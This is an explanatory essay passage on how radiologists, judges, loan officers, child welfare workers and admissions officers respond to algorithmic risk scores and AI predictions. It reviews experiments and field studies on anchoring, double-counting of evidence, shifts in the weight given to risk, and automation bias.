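Ignoring the overlap can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, while the program estimates 30%. Because 30% is higher than the 10% base rate, it looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who gives this evidence a weight of 0.26 moves from 50% to about 59%. But the program reached 30% by analysing the same shadow, which it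 rated as less alarming than the radiologist did. Among patients for whom this radiologist estimates 50% and the program 30%, perhaps 40% have the condition, so the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

The radiologist is counting the X-ray twice, just as a low salary was counted twice in the other example. Anchoring would instead have drawn the radiologist towards 30%. In the experiment, radiologists' probability estimates rose on average when the program's were between 20% and 60%, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them. Some of that rise could come from radiologists averaging their estimates with the program's, which raises any estimate that started below the program's.

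Agarwal and colleagues used the model to sort the readings into three groups:

- In about 25% of readings, the model implied a move in the right direction that did not go too far. Advice brought these radiologists 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict.
- In about 52%, the direction was right but the move could be too large. Advice left them 3.2 points further away.
- In about 23%, the direction was wrong. Advice left them 4.2 points further away.

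These effects almost cancel when weighted by their shares, so the average barely moved. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of error in theory. In its model, a person combines private information with a recommendation imperfectly, so the recommendation can make decisions worse as well as better.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, a hospital should usually leave a case either to the program or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the program's probability. That might change if radiologists learned to combine the probability correctly with their own reading. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate program would presumably handle more of the cases. But it would still use the same X-ray as the radiologist, so their information would still overlap.

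Some radiologists did benefit from the advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and 15 conditions, and found that those who were less accurate alone tended to gain more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, also gained more. A radiologist one standard deviation better calibrated improved by about half a percentage point more, which is about the size of the average improvement. People who know how reliable their own judgement is may be better able to decide when to follow advice. But the association weakened under some other measures of calibration, and the study is not a replication because it used the same readings.

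In a fact-checking study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people also responded too little to an AI's confident predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with its predictions, though showing the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. In the radiology results, by contrast, uncertain predictions did harm.

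*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) uses hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries that is usually a clot. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that an AI tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. If they saw broadly similar patients, differences that large probably reflect personal habit more than information about the patient. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, a radiologist and the tool both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Many of those diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment can also clear a clot in that time, and patients who have a second scan are not a random sample.

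### A photograph the algorithm never saw

People who have information an algorithm lacks can sometimes do better with its help than either would alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, asked people to estimate house prices with suggestions from an AI model that had only a table of data about each house. The participants also had a photograph. Their estimates were more accurate than both the model's and people's unaided estimates, a result that experiments on human-AI teams have rarely produced.

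Hemmer and colleagues measure how much a person and an AI gain by working together, starting from the errors of whichever is better alone. In their invented example of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. The pair could therefore remove up to 13 errors. They could remove eight by adopting the person's correct answer, and the other five only by finding an answer that neither had alone. Suppose they use the person's answer in three of the eight cases and solve three of the five that both got wrong, but get two decisions wrong that the AI had right. Together they then make nine errors, a net gain of four out of a possible 13.

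In the house-price experiment, the photograph increased both the number of improvements people could contribute and the gain they achieved. It therefore added useful information, and people used at least some of it. But this does not show that they recognised which photographs mattered. Opposite errors in price estimates can cancel, so someone who always averaged the two starting estimates might also beat both.

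The setting also favoured averaging because every house came with a photograph. Participants nearly always had something to add, so a fixed weight would have reduced their accuracy relatively little. In the demand experiment, private information was valuable only some of the time, and people adjusted poorly to whether it was. Loan files are closer to the demand experiment, because few contain important information that the algorithm lacks, such as a recently signed contract for a new job.

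### What decisions reveal about the information behind them

Outside an experiment, researchers don't control what a reviewer knows, so they have to infer it from decisions and outcomes. Alur and colleagues did this by comparing emergency patients with identical inputs.

Few of those patients shared exactly the same inputs, so Alur and colleagues also grouped patients whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Within such a group, the predictions of every model of that type have almost no correlation with patients' outcomes. If physicians' decisions still correlate with outcomes, the physicians must be contributing something that those models can't. Using models limited to a sequence of at most three questions, the researchers reduced more than 5,000 patient profiles to seven groups. Physicians' judgements still helped to predict which patients would come to harm.

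The larger groups make the result statistically stronger but harder to interpret, because physicians may have used the recorded inputs in ways that three questions cannot capture. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to college advisers' actions.

A reviewer can pass such a test without improving decisions. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical inputs and a score of 30%, and 24 of them have new contracts. An officer lends to those 24 and to 16 others who made a good impression at interview but are no safer than the rest. About nine of the 40 borrowers default, or 22.5%, while 35% of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted. The officer's decisions clearly carry information, but the nine defaults cost as much as 51 repaid loans bring in, and only 31 borrowers repay, so the bank would have done better to refuse everyone.

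A bank couldn't run this test on its own records because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hospitals can record what happens to patients they send home, but treatment may prevent harm among those they admit.

Guo, Hullman and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much useful information a person's or an algorithm's decisions leave unused. Their approach compares what an ideal decision-maker could achieve with and without the information:

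unused value of a fact = best average result for someone who knows the decision and the fact − best average result for someone who knows only the decision

In the example of the 100 applicants, someone who knew only the officer's decisions could do no better than refuse everyone, because even the approved group defaults too often. Someone who also knew about the contracts would lend only to the 24 applicants who had one. Of these, 21 repay and three default, which leaves a net profit equal to that on about four repaid loans. By this measure, the officer used none of the contracts' value, despite approving every applicant who had one.

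By this measure, an officer who refused everybody with a contract and lent to everybody without one would leave nothing unused, because the decisions would reveal who had a contract. Those decisions would be terrible, so a bank would also have to check their results. It would need records of the contracts too, because the measure can only put a value on facts that are in the data. Alur and colleagues' test can detect that experts know something even if nobody has recorded what it is.

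It also cannot show why a fact went unused. An officer who never opens the envelopes misses the profit on the same four loans as one who reads every contract but refuses everyone for fear of losses.

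## How a score can change the weight given to other aims

Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it are separate steps, and a score can affect both. A loan officer who refuses everyone for fear of losses gives risk too much weight, even if the officer has estimated every risk correctly.

The bank's 15% cut-off reflects a default that costs about 5.7 times as much as turning away a good borrower:

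cut-off = cost of refusing a good borrower ÷ (cost of refusing a good borrower + cost of a default) = 1 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 15%

An officer who refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default is treating a default as nine times as costly as a lost customer, since 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. This officer would refuse the applicant with the new contract even after correctly estimating her risk at 12.5%, so better information about her would not change the decision. It could help an officer who refuses her because the score raised their estimate to 16%.

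Public decisions, such as those about bail or government loans to poor homeowners, involve the same two steps, but an accountant can't calculate the costs for them.

### Why sentences alone don't reveal the cause

*Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) reports a small experiment in which 83 criminal law students recommended sentences for two fictional men who had each stolen $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert was a middle-aged executive who had replaced his employer's jewels with fakes over a long period. William was an unemployed 21-year-old who had grabbed jewels from an open display case. About half the students also saw a score for each man's risk of reoffending, which was low for Robert and moderate to high for William.

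| Longer sentence for | Without the scores (43 students) | With the scores (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert | 17 | 8 |
| William | 13 | 23 |
| Neither | 13 | 9 |

The scores lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, when the average sentence was five years. Starr concluded that such scores increase the weight judges give to reoffending compared with other considerations. Starr may be right, but the scores may also have changed how dangerous the two men seemed. The students without scores had read the same facts about age and employment, but they may not have known how strongly those facts predict reoffending.

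Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, ran a larger experiment with 340 judges. Each judge sentenced one fictional drug offender, who was relatively poor or relatively affluent, with or without a risk score in his file. The results, as quoted by Palo Alto University, reversed when the file included a score. Without the score, the probability of a jail or prison sentence was 45.8% for the poor man and 59.5% for the affluent one. With it, the probabilities were 61.2% and 44.4%.

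The score was the same for both men, so it wasn't evidence that the poor man was more dangerous. Skeem and her colleagues suggest that judges had treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and that the score prompted them to treat it as a sign of future crime instead. If so, the judges changed how much weight they gave to blame and risk. The researchers also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read the same score as a higher chance of rearrest when the man was poor, which would be a change in perceived risk. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the judges were asked only for a sentence. The researchers chose a case in which either probation or prison was reasonable, so the effect is probably smaller in most real cases.

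A judge's decision depends on what the judge believes about risk and on what else the judge cares about, so researchers can't work out the belief from the decision alone. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the *omitted payoff* problem.

An obvious solution is to ask people both to estimate the risk and to say what they would do. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, did this with 309 judges, probation officers and other court staff, who read about a 15-year-old charged with assault. The file labelled him as low, moderate, high or very high risk. On average, participants put his chance of committing another crime within a year at 17% if the label was low, 37% if moderate, and 53% if high or very high. The label had no significant direct effect on their willingness to send him to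 a residential facility, although those who estimated a higher chance of crime were more willing to do so. But every participant saw a label, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one changes how much weight people give to risk. Asking people to estimate a risk also makes them think about it, even without a score.

### Green and Chen's experiment

Green and Chen (2021) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* by asking some people for predictions and others for decisions. They recruited 2,140 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest whether to approve government loans for home improvements. The instructions explained the aims that compete with reducing risk, such as defendants' liberty and support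 for poorer applicants.

For each setting, Green and Chen built a model from real records and selected 300 real cases. They divided the participants in two ways. Some saw the model's score, rounded to the nearest 10% and without a recommended decision, while others saw only the description of the case. About a quarter of participants predicted the risk in 40 cases and earned a bonus for accuracy, and the others made yes-or-no decisions in 30 cases.

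The people making decisions never stated how risky a case seemed to them, so Green and Chen estimated this *perceived risk* using the average prediction that other participants had made about the same case under the same condition. For example, if people who saw the score put a defendant's risk at 30% on average, Green and Chen used 30% as the perceived risk for everyone who saw the score and decided about that defendant. Each average came from about 18 predictions.

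They then fitted this equation to the decisions, where a negative decision means detention or rejection:

log odds of a negative decision = *a* + *b* × perceived risk + *S* × (*c* + *d* × perceived risk)

*S* is 1 if the person saw the score and 0 otherwise. The equation also accounted for some participants being stricter than others. If a score changes only how risky people seem, *c* and *d* should both be zero, because cases with the same perceived risk should then get the same treatment with or without the score. A positive *c* means that people who see the score make negative decisions more often, even at the lowest risk, and a positive *d* means their decisions depend more strongly on risk.

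In the pretrial setting, *d* was positive and *c* was negative. A rise of ten points in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. In the loans setting, *c* was positive and *d* was close to zero, so that the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection for an applicant with a given perceived risk. The fitted rates were:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
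|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the raw averages for loans, seeing the score lowered people's predictions of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the 15.3% of these borrowers who had actually defaulted. People who saw the score should therefore have rejected fewer applicants. But the rejection rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

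Participants did not report giving risk more weight. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four aims by how much each should matter. In the loans setting, people who hadn't seen the score gave 41 points to the likelihood of repayment, and those who had seen it gave 39, which is not a significant difference. When asked directly, people who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen infer that participants did not notice the change in their own reasoning, but the answers would look the same if their reasoning had not changed.

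### How the simulations produced the headline figures

According to Green and Chen, the change in decision-making raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points. These figures come from simulations, because no participant combined the predictions of people who saw the score with the decision-making of people who didn't.

Green and Chen fitted one set of equations for how people predict risk from the facts of a case and another for how they make decisions. Each set had a version with the score and a version without it. They applied these equations to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other borrowers and simulated the decisions 1,000 times. They combined the prediction equations with the score and the decision equations without it to estimate what would happen if the score changed only how risky people seemed.

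| | No score | Score changes predictions only | Score changes predictions and decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans rejected | 22.2% | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Gap between Black and white detention rates | about 5.6 points | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |

The 8.3 points are the difference between 14.9% and 23.2%. An agency that introduced the score would see rejections rise by only one point. The rest of the loss is loans the agency would have made if its staff had acted on their lower estimates of risk as people without the score would have.

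The change in decision-making reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial disparity. Black defendants were perceived as higher risk on average, so fewer of them benefited from the greater leniency towards people at low risk.

### Whether the curves show a change in weight

The inference relies on other people's average predictions to represent what each decision-maker believed. An average doesn't show how much people disagree, and a score probably reduces disagreement because everyone sees the same number. Less disagreement could make the fitted curve steeper even if nobody gave risk more weight.

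Suppose every participant detains a defendant whenever they personally put the risk above 45%. Without the score, individual estimates are spread around the average with a standard deviation of 26 points. With it, the standard deviation is 18. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the detention rates are:

| Average estimate | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 20% |
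| 60% | 72% | 80% |

These rates are close to the ones Green and Chen fitted, even though the 45% cut-off stays the same. A defendant whom people rate at 30% on average goes to jail only when someone's estimate is unusually high, which happens less often when people agree.

The spreads of 26 and 18 are invented, but their average of 22 is about the typical spread that Green and Chen report for the two conditions together. They don't report it separately for people who saw the score and people who didn't, so the size of any reduction is unknown. Real participants also have different cut-offs and apply them inconsistently, so the same change might require a larger increase in agreement than in this example.

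Green and Chen considered a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates, and rejected it partly because participants' confidence ratings did not change. But people can agree more without feeling more confident. They also argued that if the score made people more averse to risk in the loans setting, greater attention to risk probably explains the pretrial result too. This argument is weak because they say they don't know why the score had different effects in the two settings. The steeper pretrial curve could therefore reflect a change in weight, greater agreement or both.

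Greater agreement between estimates can't explain the loans result. Without the score, the fitted rejection rate reaches 50% only at a perceived risk of about 69%, and nearly every applicant was well below that. More uniform estimates should have reduced rejections for these applicants, just as they reduce detention for the defendant at 30%, but the fitted rejection rate doubled for many of them.

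The loans result has a different weakness. It holds only if the decision-makers' sense of risk fell by about 14 points, as the predictions did. People making predictions had to state a percentage and earned money for accuracy, so they had good reason to copy the score. People making decisions could compare applicants and reject the worst fifth or so, whatever the percentages. If they did, the score lowered the predictions without making applicants seem safer to the decision-makers, who need not have changed the weight they gave to risk.

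Green and Chen reply that almost half of the applicants whose predicted risk fell were rejected more often, and that the score is unlikely to have lowered predictors' estimates while raising decision-makers' estimates of the same people. But if the decision-makers' overall sense of risk had stayed the same, chance alone would have raised rejections for about half the applicants and lowered them for the rest. Green and Chen also found that rejections tended to fall more, or rise less, the further an applicant's predicted risk fell. This shows that decision-makers used the score to tell applicants apart, but not that they thought applicants in general were safer.

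A follow-up experiment could ask people to make all their decisions before estimating any risks. The questions about risk could not then influence the decisions, and researchers would have each person's own estimates, although people might adjust those estimates to justify their decisions.

### Evidence from judges at work

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with judges or loan officers. Green and Chen ran a smaller pretrial version twice, with 240 participants in December 2019 and 250 in May 2020. The detention rates for 100 defendants were almost perfectly correlated between the two runs, so the behaviour is repeatable among online workers, but repeating the design can't test its assumption about perceived risk.

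Research on recommendations provides better evidence that an algorithm can change how professionals weigh mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a formal model of how this could happen. In their model, a mistake costs the decision-maker more if it also went against the algorithm's recommendation, for instance because it leads to an audit or is harder to live with. If a loan officer lends against a recommendation to refuse and the borrower defaults, the officer might suffer an extra cost of 3.3 on top of the bank's 5.7. The officer's cut-off becomes:

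1 ÷ (1 + 5.7 + 3.3) = 10%

A recommendation to lend raises the cut-off instead. If refusing a good borrower against that recommendation adds 0.5 to the usual cost of 1, the cut-off becomes 1.5 ÷ 7.2, or about 21%. In both cases the officer follows the recommendation more often than the evidence justifies, so private information, such as the new contract, has less influence on the decision.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found something similar among real bail judges. The judges were in Kentucky, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of an earlier version of the paper. They already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

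The predictions given to judges stayed the same, as Albright points out, so new information about the defendants is an unlikely explanation. Albright thinks the recommendations protected judges, because a judge who releases someone on official advice gets less of the blame if the release goes badly. Some judges may also have taken the recommendation as guidance on how much risk the state was willing to accept. Either way, the judges became more willing to accept a given risk, whereas Green and Chen's loan participants seemed to become less willing. An algorithm can evidently raise or lower the weight people give to avoiding risk, depending on what it recommends.

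A judge's own circumstances also affect whether they follow a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. A mistaken release is more damaging to the judge when an election is near, even though the defendant is no more dangerous.

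In a randomised trial in a real court, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, in some cases but not others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from the trial and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from later analyses of the trial and other studies, including one of sentencing in Virginia, that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most.

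This suggests that the score didn't greatly change who goes to jail, but judges may still have given risk a different weight. Comparing rejection rates in Green and Chen's loans experiment would also have shown almost no difference, because participants' lower estimates of risk offset any increase in their aversion to it. To detect a change in weight, the researchers would have needed to record how risky the judge thought each defendant was.

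### Distortion or correction

Green and Chen regard extra weight on risk as a change in public policy that nobody has debated or voted for. A legislature that wants courts to detain more people at a given level of risk can pass a law, and critics can oppose it. If displaying a number causes the same change, the public may never learn of it, especially if officials don't notice it. The change would also most affect groups with higher measured risk. Among the released defendants in Green and Chen's pretrial data, 33% of Black defendants and 26% of white defendants had missed court or been rearrested. Past discrimination contributes to differences like this.

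Voters didn't choose the weight that people give to risk without a score, either. Suppose a bank's costs imply that it should accept applicants with up to a 15% risk of default, and its officers accept up to 25% without a score and up to 10% with one. The score makes them too strict, but it moves them from 10 percentage points away from the bank's cut-off to 5. In Green and Chen's simulated pretrial decisions, the change in decision-making also reduced detention and raised the share of decisions that matched what defendants later did from 57.7% to 60.4%. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail might welcome that change, despite the wider racial gap.

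Whether a score distorts or corrects the weight given to risk depends on how much weight risk should have. A commercial bank can calculate this from its profits and losses, but the law usually gives a judge only a list of aims. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, bases sentences mainly on blameworthiness and gives the prevention of future crime a limited role, but it doesn't specify how many extra months a given risk would justify. The analysis of the Public Safety Assessment trial also lacked a set weight for risk. It suggests that the tool's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a jurisdiction considers missed court dates and new crimes sufficiently serious, which is for the jurisdiction to decide.

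Giving a risk score more weight in sentencing might not make the public safer. Starr objects that these tools estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, while a judge needs to know how much a particular sentence would change that likelihood. Suppose a longer sentence would lower one offender's chance of reoffending from 60% to 58% and another's from 30% to 15%. A judge who gave more weight to the scores would give the first offender the longer sentence, although the extra time would reduce the second offender's risk far more.

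## What officials do with scores at work

Most participants in the anchoring experiments were students or online workers with little at stake. A child welfare worker who follows a wrong score may leave a child in danger or send investigators to a family whose child is safe. The worker has usually read a report that the algorithm never processed. Field studies observe such workers on the job, but researchers rarely control what officials see and often can't tell which decisions were right. Each study can therefore detect only some of the four failures.

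### Child welfare meetings in Douglas County

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county was introducing a new risk-scoring tool and had randomly chosen which teams could see its scores, so the teams had a score for only some of these reports.

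The tool estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years and expressed it as a score from 1 to 20. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The formula used 460 facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child welfare and benefits agencies. It used nothing from the new report, so an injury that a teacher had just reported would not affect the score, even though the team knew about it.

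Each team read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and formed a view before looking at the score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report on average, including three on the history and four and a half on the report itself. This procedure made it hard to overlook the contextual information entirely. The transcripts show which facts workers mentioned in their reasoning, but not whether they gave those facts the right weight, because the researchers did not compare the decisions with what later happened to the children.

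When a score agreed with the team's view, workers accepted it and moved on. The researchers found no case where anyone questioned such a score. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated workers, and one called a 12 a "very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score whom the authorities later removed, but nobody discussed it. This was a missed opportunity because a team can compare a probability with the level of risk it is willing to accept, whereas a score of 12 out of 20 means little by itself.

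When a score conflicted with the team's judgment, workers usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They often mentioned missing context, and some of their reasons were good. In one case, they noted that the earlier allegations concerned a parent the child did not stay with overnight. In four others, they decided against an investigation because the family already had a social worker or the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. Existing help of this kind can make a new investigation less useful, though it may not make the child safer.

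Other reasons were weaker. One team dismissed a score of 19 because the concerns behind it were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. But the score estimates how often children with such histories later leave home, so the age of the concerns is not in itself a reason to lower it. Workers also tended to assume that the score reflected parents' criminal records, which it did not. A team that knew about a parent's conviction could therefore have assumed the score already included it, and so given it no weight in their own estimate.

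Workers also criticised the tool selectively. They looked for missing context only when the score conflicted with the team's decision, although a score that omits the current allegation can also be wrong when it matches that decision. They were using contextual information partly to defend a decision they had already made.

The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions. Each additional point multiplied the odds of an investigation by an estimated 0.98 (standard error 0.04 on the log scale, 95% interval 0.91 to 1.06). Over ten points, that interval covers anything from a fall of nearly two thirds in the odds to a rise of about 80%, so 207 reports are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The transcripts are better evidence that the score had little influence, because they show workers reading it and keeping their decision.

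Only two decisions changed, both after a high score. In one, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might or might not have come from scratching. In the other, the team had rejected a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A worker became uncomfortable with that decision after seeing a score of 20, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. In both cases, people reconsidered facts they already had after seeing the score, whereas critics usually fear that scores will draw attention away from such facts.

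These workers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. They had also committed themselves to a view before seeing the score, so the study is poor evidence about officials who see a score first.

### Comparing teams with and without a score

The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), who also worked on the transcript study. Only some teams had access to scores, so comparing them with the other teams can show whether access changes decisions. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the effects of access were unexpectedly small. Teams with access were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to reject low-risk ones.

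High scores may have raised workers' estimates of the risk, or made them more afraid of missing a dangerous case. As with judges' sentences, the decisions alone don't show which explanation is right.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also randomised access to a child welfare score, and measured harm to children as well as workers' decisions. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises the trial and reports that access to the score reduced the injuries recorded by hospitals and narrowed racial and socioeconomic gaps in how often the agency intervened. Hospital injuries are a better measure of harm than later removals from home, because the agency itself decides whether to remove a child.

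The agency encouraged workers to check the score but did not require it, so Grimon and Mills measured the effect of making a score available, not of reading one. The fall in injuries is evidence against the idea that access to a score must make staff neglect the case, though it doesn't by itself show what workers paid attention to. A score that summarises a long history might leave more time for the new allegation. In Douglas County, the history took up a quarter of the average discussion, so there was time to save. A surprising score might also make a team reread the report, as the 16 did. In either case, the score would have increased the use of contextual information.

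Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Vaithianathan works at the Auckland research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool. The study found that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. It found no similar effect on high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time even though recorded use of the tool seemed to rise. Workers may have learned from the score, or they may have kept opening it without using it.

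The comparison between mornings and afternoons is weak evidence. The agency's records did not distinguish the two sessions before the tool arrived, so the researchers couldn't check whether morning teams had always decided differently. After it arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. The mix of reports also differed. The 11-percentage-point gap in investigation rates is in the opposite direction to the reduction the researchers attribute to the tool, which suggests that the sessions differed in some other important way.

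The same county's screen coloured the scores from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above each change of colour to see whether the colours themselves had an effect. Teams were more likely to investigate, and to investigate formally, when a report crossed from orange into red. Most other boundaries made no difference, and crossing from "very low" to "low" risk unexpectedly reduced investigations. Because the study tested several boundaries, at least one of these results could be chance. If the effect of red is real, the colour led workers to give a small difference in risk more weight than it deserved.

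### Two scores for the same college applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how far admissions officers follow the particular score they see, which a trial comparing a score with no score can't show. They ran the test at a selective American university in 2022. They built two models of about equal accuracy, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. Both predicted the chance of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

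The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. Among these applicants, the university admitted 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower score and 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher one. The more precise difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33:

95% interval = 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 ≈ −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points

Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were largely unaffected by which score officers saw. The interval looks narrow in percentage points, but so few of these applicants were admitted that one point is a large change in their chances. At the upper end, the higher score would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4.0% to 5.0%, an increase of more than a quarter. At the lower end, it would reduce that chance by about 6%. The study rules out officers simply copying the score, but it doesn't rule out an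 effect large enough to matter to an applicant given the lower score.

If officers followed the score, larger disagreements between the models should have had larger effects, but no such pattern appears. Where the models differed by three points, the university admitted 4.0% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower one. Where they differed by five, the result reversed, to 0.4% with the higher score and 4.7% with the lower. The five-point comparison is fragile because it involves only 462 applicants and a dozen admissions. Both comparisons use the admission rates in the paper, whose breakdown reverses the sign of the effect for half the applicants.

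The experiment tests for one mistake in how officers weigh scores, which is letting an arbitrary difference between two scores change their decision. It can't test whether having a score is better or worse than having none, because officers saw a score for every applicant. Suppose the scores led officers to skim every application with a 3 or below. Strong applicants whom both models rated that low would not get a careful reading, whichever score the officers saw. This would affect both randomised groups equally, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

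Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the small difference may mean officers gave the score little weight, or that they used it as a rough guide and ignored differences of a point or two. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models had learned to predict the university's past decisions, so the scores would have matched new decisions fairly well even if no officer had looked at the scores.

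### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County gave child welfare workers false scores, which researchers can't ethically do on purpose. The county's hotline tool sometimes retrieved zeros in place of facts about a family's past. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the score should have been for 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in 22% of calls, was too low in 53% and was too high in 24%, although most errors were small.

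Workers treated calls with similar displayed scores differently. In an earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, workers investigated almost 60% of calls whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other calls in that range. After an investigation, the agency offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. The workers had evidently looked beyond the displayed score and found information that distinguished these calls.

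The workers may not have noticed that the score was wrong. They still had the information from the call and access to the correct records, so they could see a family's past referrals even when the tool counted none. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but the data are not enough to tell.

The fault also did not occur at random. In the fuller analysis, the odds that workers investigated a call were about 1.7 times as high when the tool understated its score as when it correctly displayed the same true score. If workers had corrected the errors perfectly, the odds would have been equal, so the calls that triggered the fault must have been more serious in some way that the true score also missed. The later offers of services support this. The fault provides good evidence that workers did not rely blindly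 on the score, but it can't establish how accurately they combined the score with everything else.

The evidence is less reassuring for the label "mandatory screen-in", which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. The fault put this label on 41 calls that should not have had it. Workers investigated 57% of wrongly labelled calls in the earlier analysis, compared with 66% of all labelled calls, which suggests they caught some of the mistakes. But in the fuller analysis, they still seemed to investigate these calls more often than similar calls without the label, and fewer of the investigations seemed to lead to services. With only 41 calls, this is weak evidence of automation bias.

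De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's workers were best at catching scores that were too low. Reviewers may catch errors in one direction more easily than the other, and the direction evidently varies between workplaces.

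### Smaller racial gaps than the algorithm alone

Reviewers' decisions in Allegheny County also differed less by race than decisions based only on the algorithm's scores would have. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared, by race, the share of calls that workers investigated with the share they would have investigated if they had picked the same number of calls with the highest scores.

| | Calls involving a Black child | Other calls | Gap |
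|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Workers kept the gap where it had been before the tool was introduced. Cheng and colleagues (2022), who also interviewed workers, found a larger difference in a separate study of the same county. Lee and colleagues report a gap of 20 points for the algorithm alone and nine for the workers, and attribute the smaller gap to holistic judgement.

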